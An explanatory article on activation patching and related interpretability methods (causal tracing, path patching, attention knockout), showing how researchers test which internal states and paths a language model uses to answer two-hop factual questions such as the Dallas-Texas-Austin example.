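# Activation patching and the paths of multi-hop answers in language models: what it shows and what it cannot show about how the paths form

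## Two-hop questions and the parts of a transformer that answer them

Activation patching tests which internal states of a neural network affect its output. A researcher runs a language model on one prompt, replaces an intermediate vector with the corresponding vector from another run, and measures how the answer changes. Researchers use the method to study, among other things, how models answer multi-hop questions, which require chaining two or more facts.

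"The capital of the state containing Dallas is" is a two-hop question. A person would complete it by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. If a model writes out its working, "Texas" appears in the text and anyone can see the intermediate step. But a model can also produce "Austin" as its next word, without writing that step. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of the field by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), calls this implicit reasoning. In that case, the text doesn't show how the model got from the prompt to the answer.

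The Dallas prompt comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses the same template for a test set of 100 prompts, half about US states and half about other countries (for example, Toronto, Canada, Ottawa).

In symbols, the task is

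$$r_2(r_1(e_1)) = e_3$$

where $e_1$ is Dallas, $r_1$ is the relation "state containing", $r_2$ is "capital of" and $e_3$ is Austin. The middle item, $e_2 = r_1(e_1)$, is Texas. It is the bridge entity, and it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Putting Oakland in place of Dallas keeps both relations and changes all three entities, to Oakland, California and Sacramento, which makes the Oakland prompt a convenient partner for experiments.

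Models are far from reliable at answering two-hop questions. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes the earlier evidence as mixed: without written steps, models often fail these questions even when they can answer each hop separately, but they sometimes succeed. A later forum post, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of a set of two-hop questions correctly and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 17%. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 to the prompt as filler raised these scores to 60% and 31%. Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning cannot be turned off, so its scores rely on a workaround. The filler contains no information about the question, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute. To see why that might matter, one needs to know how a transformer is built.

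### From the prompt to the answer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a position. Suppose for simplicity that every word of the Dallas prompt is one token. There are then eight positions, with "Dallas" at the seventh and "is" at the eighth. The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, picture the result as a grid of vectors, one for each position and layer. The vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

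$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ is the output of its multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each layer adds to the vector it receives and passes the sum on. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Because it accumulates, an attention head can recover information that an earlier component wrote many layers before, as *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) points out.

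An MLP works on the vector at a single position. An attention head at position $i$ combines vectors from that position and all earlier ones. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output as

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies from it, and the attention weight $a_{i,j}$ determines how much. In a standard transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information from one position to another. *Sightline* (2026) notes that hybrid models are an exception, because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also move information across positions.

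In the Dallas prompt, no position receives anything from later ones, so the vectors at the first six positions are the same whether the city is Dallas or Oakland. Anything specific to the city must be at "Dallas" or "is". The model computes its answer from the vector at "is", so some attention head must carry information there from "Dallas". That information might be the identity of the city, which would leave both hops to the final position. It might be "Texas". It might even be "Austin", because "capital" and "state" come before the city and are available at its position.

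The order of the layers also matters, because a component that turns Texas into Austin must come after whatever produced Texas. If a model stores the capital of Texas only in its early layers and works out "Texas" only in its late ones, it may answer both single-hop questions correctly and still fail to chain them. This would fit the measurements in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, which support the hypothesis that a transformer has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions without written steps. It doesn't need to learn them twice if it writes out the steps, presumably because once "Texas" is in the text, the model can start again from the first layer.

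After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix called the unembedding, which yields a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called the softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

where $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits mean anything. To take invented numbers, a logit of 14 for "Austin" and 11 for "Sacramento" makes Austin $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable.

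Leaving aside a final normalisation step, each logit is also a sum with one term for every attention head and MLP, plus one for the original token vector. These terms measure only direct contributions, so ranking components by the size of their terms can miss important ones. For example, a head that moves "Texas" to a later MLP may be indispensable to the answer but add almost nothing directly to the logit for "Austin".

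The matrices in these formulas are the model's weights. Training repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gives more probability to the token that comes next in its training text. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, so the model uses the same weights for the Dallas prompt as for the Oakland prompt. Activations are the vectors that components produce at one position while processing one prompt, and the model computes them afresh each time. The model stores the fact that Dallas is in Texas in its weights, but whether it uses "Texas" as a step in answering the Dallas prompt is a question about its activations.

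### Why a correct answer does not reveal its path

A model that answers "Austin" may have chained two facts, or it may have stored a direct association from Dallas to Austin that does not use Texas.

Chaining seems to require less storage than memorising each answer directly. For 1,000 cities in 50 states, with ten attributes per state, direct storage takes 10,000 associations. Chaining takes 1,000 from cities to states and 500 from states to their attributes, or 3,000 in total if the model has to store every fact twice. However, *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* shows that, with suitable training data, very small models can get stuck memorising two-hop answers one by one, even though they would perform better by composing the facts. A model can also use both solutions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of a two-step path from Dallas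 to Austin and of a shortcut operating alongside it.

Better test questions can settle the matter to some extent. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) tested models on whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, an earlier language model from Google, scored 94.4% on pairs that differed in a single word, which suggests a good grasp of how word meanings relate. It scored 2.2% on similar pairs where the word fell under a "not", which reverses the correct answer. BERT was apparently answering as if the "not" were absent, which the first test could not have shown. After further training on examples with negation, it also handled words it had not seen negated in that training. Geiger, Richardson and Potts still call such success weak evidence about a model's internals, since no formal relationship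 connects passing a generalisation test with having any particular internal structure.

### Reading a state is different from showing its use

One way to look for the intermediate answer inside the model is with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. For the Dallas case, one could collect the activations at the city's position for several hundred cities, train a classifier on some of them to name the state, and test it on the rest. Another tool is the logit lens, which Ferrando and colleagues trace to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. It applies the unembedding directly to a vector from an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, and shows which tokens score highest. If either tool recovers "Texas" from an activation, Texas is decodable there.

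A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. The vector at "Dallas" may well carry many kinds of information about the city whatever the question, so Texas could be decodable there even in a model that goes straight from Dallas to Austin. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a representation may contain information by coincidence, with no role in the model's behaviour. They add that it is hard to separate what the model has learned from what the probe has learned in its own training.

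Probes can find information at many more locations than those where it affects the model's answer. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) studied a BERT model that reached 88% accuracy on a difficult set of logical inferences between sentences. They looked for where the model represented one intermediate result, the logical relation between two noun phrases. Probes found this relation at nearly every location tested, and correcting for the probe's own ability to learn made no qualitative difference. When the researchers changed the activations, however, they found that only a small number of locations held the information in a form that affected the answer.

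The logit lens can also miss information that is present. On some models it produces implausible tokens at intermediate layers, so a researcher who does not see "Texas" there cannot conclude that it is absent.

### Where the method came from

To find out whether a model uses a state, one has to change the state and see whether the answer changes. The idea is older in statistics, where it is called causal mediation analysis. In 2001, the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the example of a drug that acts on a disease but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin.

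Vig and colleagues applied this to gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with neurons and attention heads in the role of the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of "he" to "she" of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was about 13.1. To find how much of this change passes through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man". Researchers can run a language model on the same sentence as often as they like, whereas a doctor can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

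In the same year, Geiger, Richardson and Potts developed a closely related operation, the interchange intervention, to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the network first computes the sum of the first two at some location. If it is run on 1, 2, 3, but the activation at that location is replaced with the one from a run on 4, 5, 6, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Researchers can therefore predict a specific new answer, whereas damaging a state lets them predict only that the old answer will become less likely. For the Dallas prompt, replacing the activation for Texas with one for California should produce "Sacramento".

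Meng and colleagues introduced a version they call causal tracing for single-hop questions, such as which city the Space Needle is in. They added noise to the subject's name, then restored individual activations to find which ones brought back "Seattle". In GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, MLPs in the middle layers were decisive at the subject's last token, which in the Dallas prompt would be "Dallas". Ferrando and colleagues treat all these terms as other names for activation patching.

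### The path in use and the training behind it

Two questions about the Dallas prompt are easy to confuse: which path this model uses to get from Dallas to Austin, and what in its training produced that path. Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* explains that neither has a ready answer because nobody programs these models directly, and they learn their own strategies from large amounts of data. Pan and colleagues cover the two questions in separate sections of their survey, and each requires different evidence. Researchers can investigate the path in use with a single finished model, by changing its activations while keeping its weights fixed. To study the path's origin, they need to learn how the weights came to have their values, which requires checkpoints from the training run or several models whose training differed in some known way.

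## How a single patching experiment works

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists four ingredients of a patching experiment: a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt, a site inside the model and a number that measures the model's answer. In the running example, the clean prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the corrupted prompt replaces Dallas with Oakland. The Oakland prompt is called "corrupted" only because "Austin" is no longer the answer.

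### Two prompts and three runs

The basic procedure takes three runs of the model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, but it works the same way for Dallas:

1. Run the model on the Dallas prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the Oakland prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the Oakland prompt again, but replace the activation at one chosen layer and position with the stored one from the Dallas run. Let the later layers compute their outputs from the result.

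Suppose the researcher replaces the residual stream at the city's position after layer 10 with the vector from the Dallas prompt. From layer 11 onwards, attention heads read the Dallas vector at that position, but the vector at "is" still contains whatever earlier heads copied from "Oakland". If the answer nevertheless moves from "Sacramento" towards "Austin", the Dallas vector contained something that distinguishes the two prompts, and the later layers used it.

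The two prompts need the same number of tokens, or the positions will not line up. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models handle damaged prompts, excludes every example where the two versions differ in length. If a model's tokenizer splits "Oakland" into two tokens but keeps "Dallas" as one, the researcher has to pick another city.

Each patched run tests one place, so the researcher repeats the third step for every layer and position. The Dallas prompt has eight tokens and GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a full sweep takes 384 patched runs. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) covers the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs at every position in all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, for 160 pairs of prompts. Even with prompts as short as the Dallas one, that would take 864 patched runs for each pair in each direction.

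Researchers usually plot the results as a heat map, with positions along one axis and layers along the other. For the residual stream, parts of the map are predictable in advance. Patching the first six positions has no effect, because their vectors are the same in both runs. Replacing the vector at "Oakland" before the first layer restores "Austin" completely, because it turns the run into a copy of the Dallas run. Replacing the vector at "is" after the last layer also restores it completely, because the model computes its answer from that vector. The map will therefore show strong effects at the city in the early layers and at "is" in the late ones, whatever the model does in between. The informative part is where the effect moves from one position to the other, because attention heads carry the city-specific information across there.

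The choice of activation also determines what the experiment tests. Replacing a residual stream vector tests the combined output of all earlier layers at that position. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend starting with the residual stream, then patching individual components, and only then testing the connections between components, which requires path patching.

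### Scoring the effect of a patch

To compare results across prompts, researchers usually express the effect as a share of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $m$ is the measure of the answer, for example the probability of "Austin". Suppose, to take invented numbers, that this probability is 0.80 in the Dallas run, 0.10 in the Oakland run and 0.66 in the patched run. The effect is then

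$$\frac{0.66 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = \frac{0.56}{0.70} = 0.80$$

The patch has restored 80% of the difference. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean value. A negative effect means the patch made "Austin" even less likely than it was in the Oakland run, and an effect above 1 means the patch made "Austin" more likely than it was in the Dallas run. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) applies the same formula to a model for tables of data, whose output is a single number rather than a word.

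The scores in a heat map do not add up to 1, because different scores can measure largely the same information. For example, the residual stream at the city's position might score 0.80 after layer 10 and 0.80 again after layer 11, since the second vector contains most of what was in the first.

### Restoring an answer and breaking it

The experiment described so far, called denoising, restores part of a clean run inside a corrupted one. Researchers can also do the reverse, called noising. They run the model on the Dallas prompt, insert an activation from the Oakland run and see whether the model stops answering "Austin".

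The two may give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with two imaginary circuits. In each, components A and B feed into a component C, and only C is connected to the output. One circuit needs clean values from both A and B, while the other needs a clean value from only one of them.

| | Restore only A in a corrupted run (denoising) | Corrupt only A in a clean run (noising) |
|---|---|---|
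| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The answer breaks |
| C needs either A or B | The answer returns | No effect, because B is still clean |

Denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the answer, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If C needs both inputs, A is necessary but not sufficient, so only noising detects it. If C needs only one of them, A is sufficient but not necessary, so only denoising detects it. A positive result from either test establishes only the property being tested.

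A patch can leave the output unchanged even when it restores information that the answer depends on. This happens in the circuit that needs both inputs when only A is restored. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, explains that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was somewhere else. That is a reasonable first guess, but it is wrong for this circuit.

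Another imaginary example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows that sufficiency is also easy to over-interpret. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". If the corrupted prompts are random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both original words, while denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the neuron's output is enough because its clean value already includes the head's effect, so the result does not show that the neuron can produce "Prize" without the head.

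If each direction misses a different kind of circuit, comparing the two should help tell the circuits apart. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) build a method on this idea in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They add a third kind of circuit, in which the contributions of A and B add up, and show that both directions find it. Connections that only noising finds therefore belong to circuits that need both inputs, and connections that only denoising finds belong to circuits that need either. In language models, the either-input circuits typically linked backup paths for the same function, while the both-input circuits often joined paths with different functions that were all necessary. Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they tend to miss backups. If the two searches don't work at the same scale, the method puts some additive connections in the wrong group.

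In real models, the effect of one component can depend on the state of another, even though components are not simply on or off. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and Mueller, 2026) proves that the usual patching score combines a component's own effect with these interactions. In a well-studied circuit in GPT-2, the interactions made some components look more important than they were and hid others entirely. The interactions grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations, which is a reason to choose prompts that differ as little as possible.

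With a matched pair such as Dallas and Oakland, the same patched run can count as either noising or denoising. Inserting an Oakland activation into the Dallas run is noising if the researcher wants to know what maintains "Austin", and denoising if she wants to know what produces "Sacramento". *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* uses this by running denoising twice, swapping the prompts' roles the second time. It treats the two sets of results as the recovery of two different answers, and does not claim they show that a single circuit is both necessary and sufficient.

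### Random noise or a matched prompt

For causal tracing, Meng and colleagues used Gaussian noise instead of a second prompt. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. They used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already predicted correctly and drew new noise ten times for each.

The noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single residual stream vector at the subject's last token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points, a little under half of the loss. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. This contrast is part of the evidence for the hypothesis that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about the subject. Some prompts differed from the average pattern. In one about the location of Mitsubishi Electric,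 the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not the last token of the name.

Noise is convenient because it works for any prompt, but the researcher has to decide how much to add. When Meng and colleagues reduced the noise to one standard deviation, it damaged the model's answers so little that patching had hardly anything to restore.

Zhang and Nanda tested whether the results held under a different kind of corruption. They assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same length but different answers, so each could serve as the corrupted version of the other. GPT-2 XL gave the correct answers an average probability of 49.0%. They restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five layers at a time. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was much less visible with matched prompts. Across different window sizes, the peaks with noise were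 two to five times as high as those with matched prompts.

Noise does not always exaggerate, however. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, matched prompts gave sharper peaks than noise did, by a factor of up to four. On multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. On another task, in which GPT-2 small had to complete a range of years with a later year, the two methods picked out mostly different attention heads. Matched prompts largely identified the heads that earlier research had found, while the results with noise showed little clear pattern.

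Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise interferes with the model's normal workings as well as removing information. Their evidence comes from sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had mapped a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, including name mover heads, which copy a name from the sentence into the answer. These heads' attention to the correct name averaged 0.58 across 500 clean prompts. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the correct answer, and the heads' attention shifted to it, as it would in any normal sentence. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention between the names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21.

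The difference affected what patching could recover. Certain earlier heads influence where the name movers attend. Restoring their output brought the normalised effect to 1.04 with the matched prompt, but only to 0.49 with noise. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative but recommend matched prompts whenever suitable ones exist. A matched prompt does not remove the problem entirely, because inserting a state can itself push a model outside its normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows this for many kinds of intervention.

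### Probability or logit difference

Meng and colleagues measured effects as changes in the probability of the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. In the running example, this is the logit for "Austin" minus the logit for "Sacramento".

One reason is that a component's direct contribution is roughly additive in the logits, but it can change the probability by very different amounts. Suppose "Austin" and "Sacramento" are the only possible answers and a component adds 2 to the logit difference. If the difference was −1 beforehand, the probability of "Austin" rises from 27% to 73%. If it was −6, the probability rises from 0.2% to 1.8%. A heat map of probabilities would make the component look decisive in the first case and irrelevant in the second.

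The logit difference also filters out components that do not affect the choice between the two answers. For example, a head that raises the logits of all city names equally would make "Austin" more probable but leave the logit difference between "Austin" and "Sacramento" unchanged.

Probability is also less reliable for detecting components that work against the correct answer. The circuit for the "John and Mary" sentences contains two such heads. In the corrupted runs, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which put the lower threshold at about −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so they would have missed it using probability alone. When they replaced all the names in the sentence with unrelated ones, the probability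 of the correct name fell to 0.0005, and they could detect the two heads only with the logit difference.

The metric can change which token appears to matter most. Zhang and Nanda used matched prompts on factual questions to compare the total effect at the subject's last token with the total effect at its middle tokens. The last token's effect was 4.33 times as large when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times as large in logit difference. With noise instead of matched prompts, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect in logit difference. This weakens the case for treating the subject's last token as the main site of factual recall, at least in that dataset.

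The logit difference can also mislead. In the Oakland run, "Sacramento" has a high logit, and a patch that just damages the model is likely to reduce it. The difference between "Austin" and "Sacramento" then increases even though the patch hasn't raised the logit for "Austin". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately and computing several metrics, which takes little extra work once the runs are done. They are more wary of using accuracy for exploration, because a component can contribute a lot without changing which token the model ranks first. Practice still varies, and *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) ranks attention heads by their effect on the probability of the expected token.

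### One layer or several

In the experiments by Meng and colleagues, restoring the output of a single MLP generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. The 6.6 points reported above are the effect of restoring all ten layers, not just the one at the centre.

To see how much the windows contributed, Zhang and Nanda also restored each layer separately and added up the effects. With the original combination of noise and probability, windows of three, five and ten layers produced peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the corresponding sums. At least two explanations are possible. The layers may do something together that none can do alone, like the circuit that needs both inputs, or restoring several layers at once may stop corrupted information from building up between them. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and using windows only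 if the individual effects are small.

### What changing the prompt isolates

Patching can only detect differences between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts will find components that deal with the person, but not components that determine the answer should be a country, because those behave the same way in both runs. Similarly, patching with the Oakland prompt can show how the model handles the city, but not how it handles the word "capital".

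One can change each part of the Dallas prompt in turn while keeping its length at eight words:

| Part changed | Corrupted prompt | Bridge entity | Answer | Positions where activations can differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | The capital of the state containing Oakland is | California | Sacramento | 7 and 8 |
| First relation | The capital of the country containing Dallas is | United States | Washington | 5 to 8 |
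| Second relation | The motto of the state containing Dallas is | Texas | Friendship | 2 to 8 |

Suppose a researcher uses each of these as the corrupted prompt and restores the same activation from the Dallas run. If the activation represents only the city, restoring it should have an effect only when the city differs. If it represents the answer, restoring it should have an effect in all three experiments. If it represents Texas, restoring it should have an effect when the city or the first relation differs, but not when the second relation does, because Texas is the bridge entity in the motto prompt too.

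That last pattern would suggest, but not prove, that the model had worked out "Texas" at that point. The same three results would occur if the activation contained "Dallas" and "state" as separate pieces of information that the model had not yet combined.

The choice of which input to corrupt can reverse a conclusion about whether part of a model takes part in the reasoning. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer transformer on a two-step arithmetic task. Given three numbers, the model has to multiply the first two and add 1, then multiply the result by the third and add 1 again, all modulo 50. Between the question and the answer, it has six extra positions for computation, called latent thoughts. When they corrupted the third number, restoring activations at the latent thoughts recovered none of the lost accuracy, whereas restoring the answer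 position after the second layer recovered all of it. That test alone would have made the latent thoughts look irrelevant. But when they corrupted the second number, restoring the position just before the latent thoughts recovered up to 100%, and restoring the first latent thought recovered about 80%. Those positions carry the intermediate result, and the third number reaches the answer by another route.

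In the "John and Mary" sentences, the results also depended on which names were corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they missed at least two of the three name mover heads with every metric. When they instead corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", they found all three with five of the six combinations of corruption method and metric. Researchers can easily plan from the start to change different parts of a prompt. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines how models count letters, corrupts "The number of a's in apple is" by changing either the word or the letter.

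Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to the prompt while a researcher is still looking for the relevant components, because they make it easier to tell what each component responds to. To confirm a proposed circuit, the researcher should instead use prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. For the Dallas example, that would include many cities and several choices for each relation. The researcher then corrupts all the components outside the circuit at once and checks whether the model still answers correctly.

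Using more prompts also reduces the risk that a result is a fluke, but it does not address every source of instability. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) separates instability due to the sample of prompts from instability due to the choice of corruption and other settings. Averaging over more city pairs should reduce the first kind, but it cannot show what would have happened with noise instead of Oakland. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, so it analyses each template separately. The path that patching finds for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" may therefore not be the one the model uses for "Dallas is in a state whose capital is".

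## From important components to the connections between them

Suppose a sweep over the Dallas prompt finds two components that matter: an attention head at "is" that reads from "Dallas", and a later MLP at the same position. The head might bring "Texas" to the final position, where the MLP turns it into "Austin". Or the head might raise the logit for "Austin" on its own, while the MLP gets its information about the city from a different head. In both cases, patching either component would change the answer. A list of important components therefore doesn't identify the path, because it leaves out which components receive information from which.

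### Direct and indirect effects

Take an invented example with three quantities:

$$b = 3a, \qquad y = a + 2b$$

Raising $a$ by 1 raises $b$ by 3, so $y$ rises by 1 + 6 = 7, which is the total effect of $a$ on $y$. Raising $a$ while holding $b$ at its old value gives the direct effect, which is 1. Leaving $a$ alone but raising $b$ by 3, as if $a$ had risen by 1, gives the indirect effect through $b$, which is 6.

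A researcher who patches a component and lets the later layers compute as usual measures the component's total effect. For the head in the Dallas prompt, this includes its direct effect on the logits and its indirect effects through the MLP and every other later component.

The two effects add up to the total here because the equations are linear. If $b = a$ and $y = ab$, raising $a$ from 1 to 2 raises $y$ from 1 to 4, a total effect of 3. The direct and indirect effects are each 1. The remaining 1 appears only when both inputs to $y$ change together. Transformers contain many such products, since an attention head multiplies what it copies by a weight that depends on the activations. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and Mueller found that these interactions could distort patching scores.

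Whether an influence counts as direct also depends on how the researcher divides up the model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treated one attention head's influence on another as direct even if it passed through MLPs, as long as it didn't pass through a third head. This suited their study, which focused on attention heads. For the Dallas prompt, the same definition could hide the MLP that turns "Texas" into "Austin".

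### Path patching step by step

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure the influence of one component on another. With the head as the sender and the MLP as the receiver, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the Dallas prompt and on the Oakland prompt, and store the activations from both.
2. Run the Dallas prompt again, replacing the head's output with the one from the Oakland run. Freeze the other components between the head and the MLP at their original Dallas outputs.
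3. Record the input that the MLP receives in this run.
4. Run the Dallas prompt once more, with the head unchanged, and insert only the recorded input at the MLP. Let everything after the MLP compute as usual.
5. Measure how much the logit difference between "Austin" and "Sacramento" has changed.

Freezing the other components in step 2 stops the change from reaching the MLP indirectly. Leaving the head unchanged in step 4 stops it from reaching the answer by a route that avoids the MLP. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, the recorded input is easy to write down, leaving aside normalisation:

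$$x_{\text{recorded}} = x_{\text{Dallas}} + (o_{\text{Oakland}} - o_{\text{Dallas}})$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input and $o$ is the head's output. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the same procedure would give 6 for the connection from $a$ to $b$ and 1 for the connection from $a$ to $y$.

Wang and colleagues used path patching on the "John and Mary" sentences, working backwards from the answer. They patched the direct connection from each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads to the logits, taking the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. A few late heads, including the three name movers, had large effects.

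They then looked for heads that influence the name movers. An attention head has three kinds of input: a query from the current position, and a key and a value from each position it can read. The match between query and keys determines where the head attends, and the values determine what it copies. Four earlier heads strongly affected the name movers' queries. These heads attend to the second "John" and make the name movers attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". Tracing these four heads' values back led to four more heads, which detect that "John" has already appeared.

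The final circuit contains 26 heads in seven groups. Path patching showed which heads influence each other, but learning what the connections carry took further experiments. These showed that the four heads that steer the name movers send two signals, one for the name "John" and one for the position where it first appeared. Normally, the logit for "Mary" exceeded the logit for "John" by 3.55. Patching in a reversed name signal lowered this difference to 1.77, and patching in a reversed position signal lowered it to −0.99. With both reversed, it was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

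### Testing a set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalise the method from single connections to any set of paths between input and output. They use a small network with two layers, each of which adds its output to its input:

$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path through the network. Giving each appearance its own copy of the input makes it possible to change one path and leave the others alone:

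$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

To test the claim that $f_1$ does not use the output of $f_0$, one replaces only $x_3$ with a different input. If the claim is true, the output stays the same.

A hypothesis in this framework is a list of paths that supposedly matter. Every path on the list receives the original input $x_r$, and all the others receive a counterfactual input $x_c$. The average unexplained effect is

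$$\text{AUE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\right]$$

where $G_H$ is the output with the unlisted paths changed and $\delta$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. A perfect hypothesis scores 0. Dividing by the score of a baseline hypothesis and subtracting from 1 gives the proportion explained.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on induction heads, which help a model repeat earlier text. If "Nathan" has appeared as the tokens "N" and "athan", then at the next "N" an induction head finds the earlier "athan" and copies it. In the standard account, an earlier head marks "athan" as the token that came after "N". The induction head's query comes from the current "N", its key from that mark, and its value from "athan" itself. The researchers tested this account on a two-layer model without MLPs, then added paths that first pass through other heads in the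 first layer.

| Input to the induction heads | Explained by the standard account | Explained with the added paths |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three at once | 28.2% | 48.6% |

On this scale, 0% is no better than assuming that the induction heads do nothing. The standard account includes the right components but leaves out routes that carry much of the information to them. Testing only the components would have given no reason to suspect this.

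The number of paths doubles with each attention layer or MLP, because information can go through it or skip it. A model with 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs has $2^{24}$ paths, or nearly 17 million, before counting separate heads or positions. Researchers therefore test only selected sets of paths, and a poor selection can miss the path that matters.

### Blocking attention between two positions

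To test only whether information moves from one position to another, researchers can use a simpler intervention. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, block attention between chosen positions, a method they call attention knockout. Before the softmax turns attention scores into weights, they set the score for the blocked position to $-\infty$ in every head of a given layer. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, that position's weight becomes zero, and the other positions share all the attention.

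They used about 1,200 single-hop questions that each model answered correctly, such as who owns Beats Music. They blocked attention in nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and in five at a time in GPT-J. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention from the last position to the rest of the prompt reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position apparently receives information about the relation first and about the subject later.

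In the Dallas prompt, blocking attention from "is" to "Dallas" in every layer would make the answer independent of the city, because "is" has no other source of information about it. Since that result is certain in advance, it is more informative to block a few layers at a time and see which ones transfer the information.

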